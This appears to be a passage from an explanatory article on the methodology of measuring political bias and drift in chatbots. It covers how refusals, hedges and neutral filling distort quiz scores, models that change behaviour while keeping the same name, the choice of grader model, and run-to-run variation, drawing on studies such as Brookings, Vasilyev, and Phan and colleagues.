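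4. Did the prompt, the interface and the settings stay the same? This includes the system prompt, the type of account and how many times the researchers asked again.
5. Is the change larger than the difference between two runs of the same version?

Researchers often neglect the fifth question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of how models change over time and finds that none states the smallest change it could reliably detect. The closest it finds to a proper baseline is a test in which Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 version twice.

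### A rightward shift in ChatGPT

In *Turning right?* (2025), Liu, Panwang and Gu gave the Political Compass Test to older and newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gizmodo reports that the models still leaned left overall, but that newer versions of both showed a "clear and statistically significant rightward shift" on economic and social issues.

Statistical significance addresses only the fifth question. The first two matter at least as much for these models, because the 2023 versions that Röttger and colleagues tested almost never answered the plain prompt. Anyone who scores such versions on the Political Compass has to force a choice, ask repeatedly or fill in the missing answers.

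Suppose an older version scores −6 on an axis from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and answers everything. A newer version has the same views but declines a fifth of the items at random, and the researcher fills those in with random choices, which average about zero. The newer version then scores about −4.8, which looks like a move of 1.2 points to the right. It declines a fifth of the items every time, so with enough runs this apparent shift will be highly statistically significant.

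If a study reports the answer rate, a reader can correct for the filled-in values by dividing the score by that rate. Here, −4.8 / 0.8 = −6, the same as the older version's score. This works only if the scale is centred on zero, the filled-in values average zero, and the declined items resemble the answered ones.

When a left-leaning model is scored this way, its score would shift right if it became more reluctant to answer or if its stance really moved right. Before deciding which happened, a reader of *Turning right?* should check its methods section for each version's answer rate and the rule for non-answers. The claim that Gizmodo reports supports the conclusion that the newer versions scored further right under the study's procedure, but not that they gave more right-wing answers to the same propositions.

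*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) ran the Political Compass test 100 times on each model. Both models scored in the libertarian-left quadrant, with some significant differences between them. The paper also tabulates how often each model chose each rating, which is useful because an average can hide a move from "strongly agree" to "agree". Adding a column for non-answers to a table like this would show how often each model failed to give a rating.

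Hedging can produce the same pattern as refusing. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The responses were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. The models also hedged more over time.

These two trends could be the same trend. If the scoring puts a hedge near the centre and the earlier responses were slightly left of it, more hedging will look like a drift to the right. One check is to compare only the questions on which a model took a side both before and after a release. If the drift disappears, the model has become more cautious but not more conservative.

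### Quizzes that some chatbots wouldn't take

Brookings examined whether chatbots had changed in response to the new politics in Washington. In late 2025, its researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew Research quiz, and compared the results with those Rozado published in 2024. They conclude that mainstream chatbots still lean left and that only Grok has changed noticeably.

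| Question | What Brookings discloses |
| --- | --- |
| Answer rates | Gemini consistently refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more than Claude Sonnet 4. The article gives no counts. |
| Rule for non-answers | Up to five reminders to pick an option. For two Political Compass items that Truth Search (Truth Social's chatbot) answered only once, the researchers used that answer. |
| Same items in both scores | Not stated |
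| Prompt and interface | Rozado's wording, but in chat windows, with paid accounts for four chatbots and free ones for three |
| Run-to-run variation | Three runs per question, scored by the most frequent answer |

This is more detail than most such comparisons give. The researchers have also published the individual responses, so a reader can calculate some of the missing figures.

The conclusion that chatbots haven't changed covers only the ones that answered. Gemini gave no answers, so nobody can tell from this study whether its stance moved. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked an option, but Sonnet 4.5 refused despite several reminders. Brookings describes this as a dramatic shift and suggests that Anthropic may have added safeguards. Grok is still the only exception in the headline finding because that finding is about stance. In what users get by default, Sonnet 4.5 changed at least as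 much as Grok, even though it refused only 3% of the requests in Anthropic's own test, which consists mostly of writing tasks.

When Sonnet 4.5 did pick an option, it sometimes described the choice as arbitrary and said it chose only because the researchers insisted. These responses count as ratings under the coding rules given earlier, but they are poor evidence of a stance. A comparison with Sonnet 4 should show the scores with and without them.

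The reminders make the results harder to compare with Rozado's. The Brookings researchers asked up to five more times in the same conversation, while Rozado's program made up to ten attempts. Nearly all the chatbots answered after one or two reminders, so this probably made little difference except for the few that didn't.

Taking the most frequent of three answers hides variation, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a chatbot picks "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" 40% of the time. The most frequent of three answers will be "agree" 65% of the time, so two identical tests of the same chatbot will give different results 46% of the time. This example isn't extreme, since Arya, the chatbot of the conservative social network Gab, gave differing responses to 42.5% of the questions. Anyone comparing individual answers from 2024 and 2025 should expect some to differ by chance.

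The finding about Grok is stronger, mainly because other evidence supports it. Brookings cites an analysis in which the New York Times put the same political questions to the May and July 2025 versions and found that the responses moved right on more than half of them. Comparing answers question by question is much more informative than comparing two quiz positions, though a reader would still want to know whether either version declined to answer any questions. The Pew quiz nonetheless classed Grok as an "establishment liberal", so even a real change of stance may not show up on every test.

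A neutral rating on the Pew quiz can also work like a refusal. One question asks for a rating of Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, and nearly every chatbot either gave both parties 50 or gave no rating. If an older version declines this question and a newer one gives both parties 50, the answer rate rises even though the newer version is no more willing to take a side.

### A model that changed under the same name

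These comparisons all assume that a model's name refers to the same model throughout the test. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, checked this by sending the same requests to chatbots every day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The study covered Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at High and Max effort. Twice a day, each one scored 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 (very harmful to the country in the long run) to +5 (very beneficial). Each also scored 15 hypothetical reforms.

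Opus 5 was markedly more neutral on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Opus 5 went back to its usual behaviour. The table gives Opus 5's scores for the presidential actions, where the size of a score is its distance from zero.

| | Five unusual days | Other days before the release | From 22 September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of score, High | 2.04 | 2.80 | 2.81 |
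| Average size of score, Max | 1.97 | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| Scores of exactly 0, High | 8.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Scores of exactly 0, Max | 14.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Comments with words of doubt, High | 12.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Comments with words of doubt, Max | 12.5% | 6.2% | 4.8% |

Vasilyev picked out the five days by looking at the data, so testing whether they differ from the rest would be circular. Comparing all the days before the release with all the days after it avoids this, though it puts four ordinary days in the first group. That comparison still gives a significant difference on 11 of the 12 measures Vasilyev tested. The two effort settings also moved together, which suggests that the change was in whatever Anthropic was serving under both. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 has a single version, dated July, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the episode.

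A researcher who tested Opus 5 on 16 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September would have reported that the newer version had much firmer views, even if Opus 5.5 behaved just like Opus 5 on a normal day. Using the same prompt, interface and account and repeating each request on the day would not have revealed the problem, but testing Opus 5 again after the release would have.

The prompt required a score for every action, so the chatbots could avoid taking a side only by giving a 0. The prompt defined 0 as no material effect, or good and bad effects that cancel, and the scores alone can't show whether Opus 5 was making that judgement or avoiding one. The extra zeros explain only part of the change. Without them, the average size of a score still fell from about 2.8 to 2.2 at High effort and from about 3.0 to 2.3 at Max, so Opus 5 also moved closer to the middle on actions where it did take a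 side.

When a chatbot refused to score or broke the format, Vasilyev repeated the run in a new chat, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Readers therefore can't tell from the 16,500 published judgements whether Opus 5 refused more often than usual on the five neutral days.

Vasilyev also found that on six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, as August 2026 instead of January 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it gave a score of 0 more than twice as often (4.6% against 2.1%). Vasilyev detected the change only by asking the model for its cutoff every day. Opus 5 gave the same cutoff throughout, so this check would have missed its neutral days.

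The third change, on 27 September, was permanent. Mistral moved the account to a new interface, and the average size of its scores for the presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. To a user, it looked mostly like a renamed menu option. Vasilyev advises treating Mistral's data as coming from two different systems.

Using an API doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same, because the provider can point the same model name at an updated version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Developers often offer snapshots with a date in the name, which are a safer choice.

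The daily record also helps with the fifth question, because it shows how much judgements vary when nothing obvious has changed. Two runs on the same day gave scores that differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Gemini and the Claude models. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev thinks the main reason is that the order of the actions changed each day but not between runs on the same day. A researcher who sends identical prompts one after another will therefore underestimate the normal variation. It's better to spread the runs over several days, shuffle the items, and alternate between the two versions.

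### Refusals as a separate measure

OpenAI and Anthropic now score refusals separately in their own tests of political bias. This prevents refusals from being counted as moderate opinions, but it solves only part of the problem.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political perspectives each. GPT-5 Thinking grades every response for five kinds of bias, including "political refusals", and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than GPT-4o and o3, and did better on all five measures.

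If that is right, GPT-5 didn't reduce its bias score simply by refusing more, because refusals without a valid reason count against it. A political quiz that fills in missing answers as neutral can't rule this out. But the article's text gives no figures for the separate measures, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the 30% reduction. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own answers.

OpenAI also partly decides what counts as a refusal, because the measure leaves out refusals that are justified under its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If OpenAI revised the Spec between two model versions, the refusal score could change even if both versions declined the same requests. A comparison over time should apply the same edition of the Spec to both versions.

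Another of the five measures penalises a model for presenting political opinions as its own, which most questionnaires require. OpenAI lists this behaviour among the most common kinds of bias it found. A version that improves on this measure will probably decline to answer more of the Political Compass test, which could make it look more moderate in a study that uses the test.

Anthropic's November 2025 test uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides, with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. A grader model judges whether the two responses in a pair are equally good, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused. The even-handedness score comes from the first judgment. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1,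 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. eWeek gives Sonnet 4.5 a score of 94%. A one-point difference in either direction is very little evidence of how the two Claude models compare.

These scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader and checked a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5. In the appendix to its post, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, and instead remarked, for example, that the issue is complex. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. Responses like this are hedges, and a test that measures even-handedness and refusals separately can easily miss them. If a developer changes the grader when it releases a new version, the scores may change for that reason alone.

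*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs Anthropic's pairs on more recent models and reports the refusal rate next to the even-handedness score.

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals | Acknowledges opposing views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
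| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude have almost the same even-handedness scores, but Gemini refuses eight times as often as GPT-5.5. Without the refusal rates, a reader would assume that all three treat users about equally well.

The refusal rate doesn't show which requests a model refused. Refusing both requests in a pair can count as even-handed, but refusing only one normally doesn't. Gemini's 8% rate means 16 refusals in every 100 pairs. Only nine of those pairs were uneven, so if every one-sided refusal counts against even-handedness, at most nine refusals can be one-sided. The other seven or more must come from at least four pairs in which Gemini refused both requests. Leaving those pairs out still gives Gemini a score of about 90%. But if a version refused both sides of half its pairs and scored 91%, its score on the pairs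 it engaged with would be 82%. When refusal rates are high, the even-handedness score should cover only pairs that both versions engaged with, for the same reason that questionnaire scores should use matched items.

Phan and colleagues also built a test with 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and gun rights, which asks models to argue that each subject is good or bad. Its Sentiment Consistency score measures whether the tone is the same for both sides, and its Helpfulness Consistency score measures how fully the model does what the user asked. They use both scores because a model that is equally vague about everything does well on the first, and one that argues whatever the user wants does well on the second.

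The results for older releases show why one score isn't enough:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Claude 3 Opus has the highest sentiment score of all the releases that Phan and colleagues list, and the lowest helpfulness score. Judged by sentiment alone, Claude became much more biased between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.1, but Claude 3 Opus may have scored well mainly because it wrote so little that could favour either side. To check this, the researchers would have to compare sentiment on the pairs where both versions gave a full response.

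Helpfulness Consistency is also a misleading name, because the score measures how helpful a model is on average. The grader rates each response separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the researchers average the ratings. If a partially helpful response earns half marks, a model that fully helped with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, and so would a model that partially helped with every request. The fall from 86.8% to 50.8% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 refused more, hedged more or did both.

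The system prompt can also change the scores. Anthropic adds instructions on even-handedness to conversations with Claude Opus 4.7 on its website but not through the API. When Phan and colleagues added these instructions themselves, the model's sentiment score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The rise in the sentiment score is larger than the difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7. The average of the two scores barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%, so publishing only the average would have hidden both shifts.

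Phan and colleagues placed models on a single political scale by asking them to choose between pairs of US policies. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused, and they counted each refusal as an even split between the two policies, which is a form of neutral fill. They left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because it almost always refused when its estimated preferences for the two policies were close. An even split is a reasonable guess for a near-tie, but they don't report how many times Claude refused or whether those refusals were near-ties. Claude scored −5.0 and GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, where negative numbers are closer to the Democrats. Some of that difference may come from Claude's refusals.
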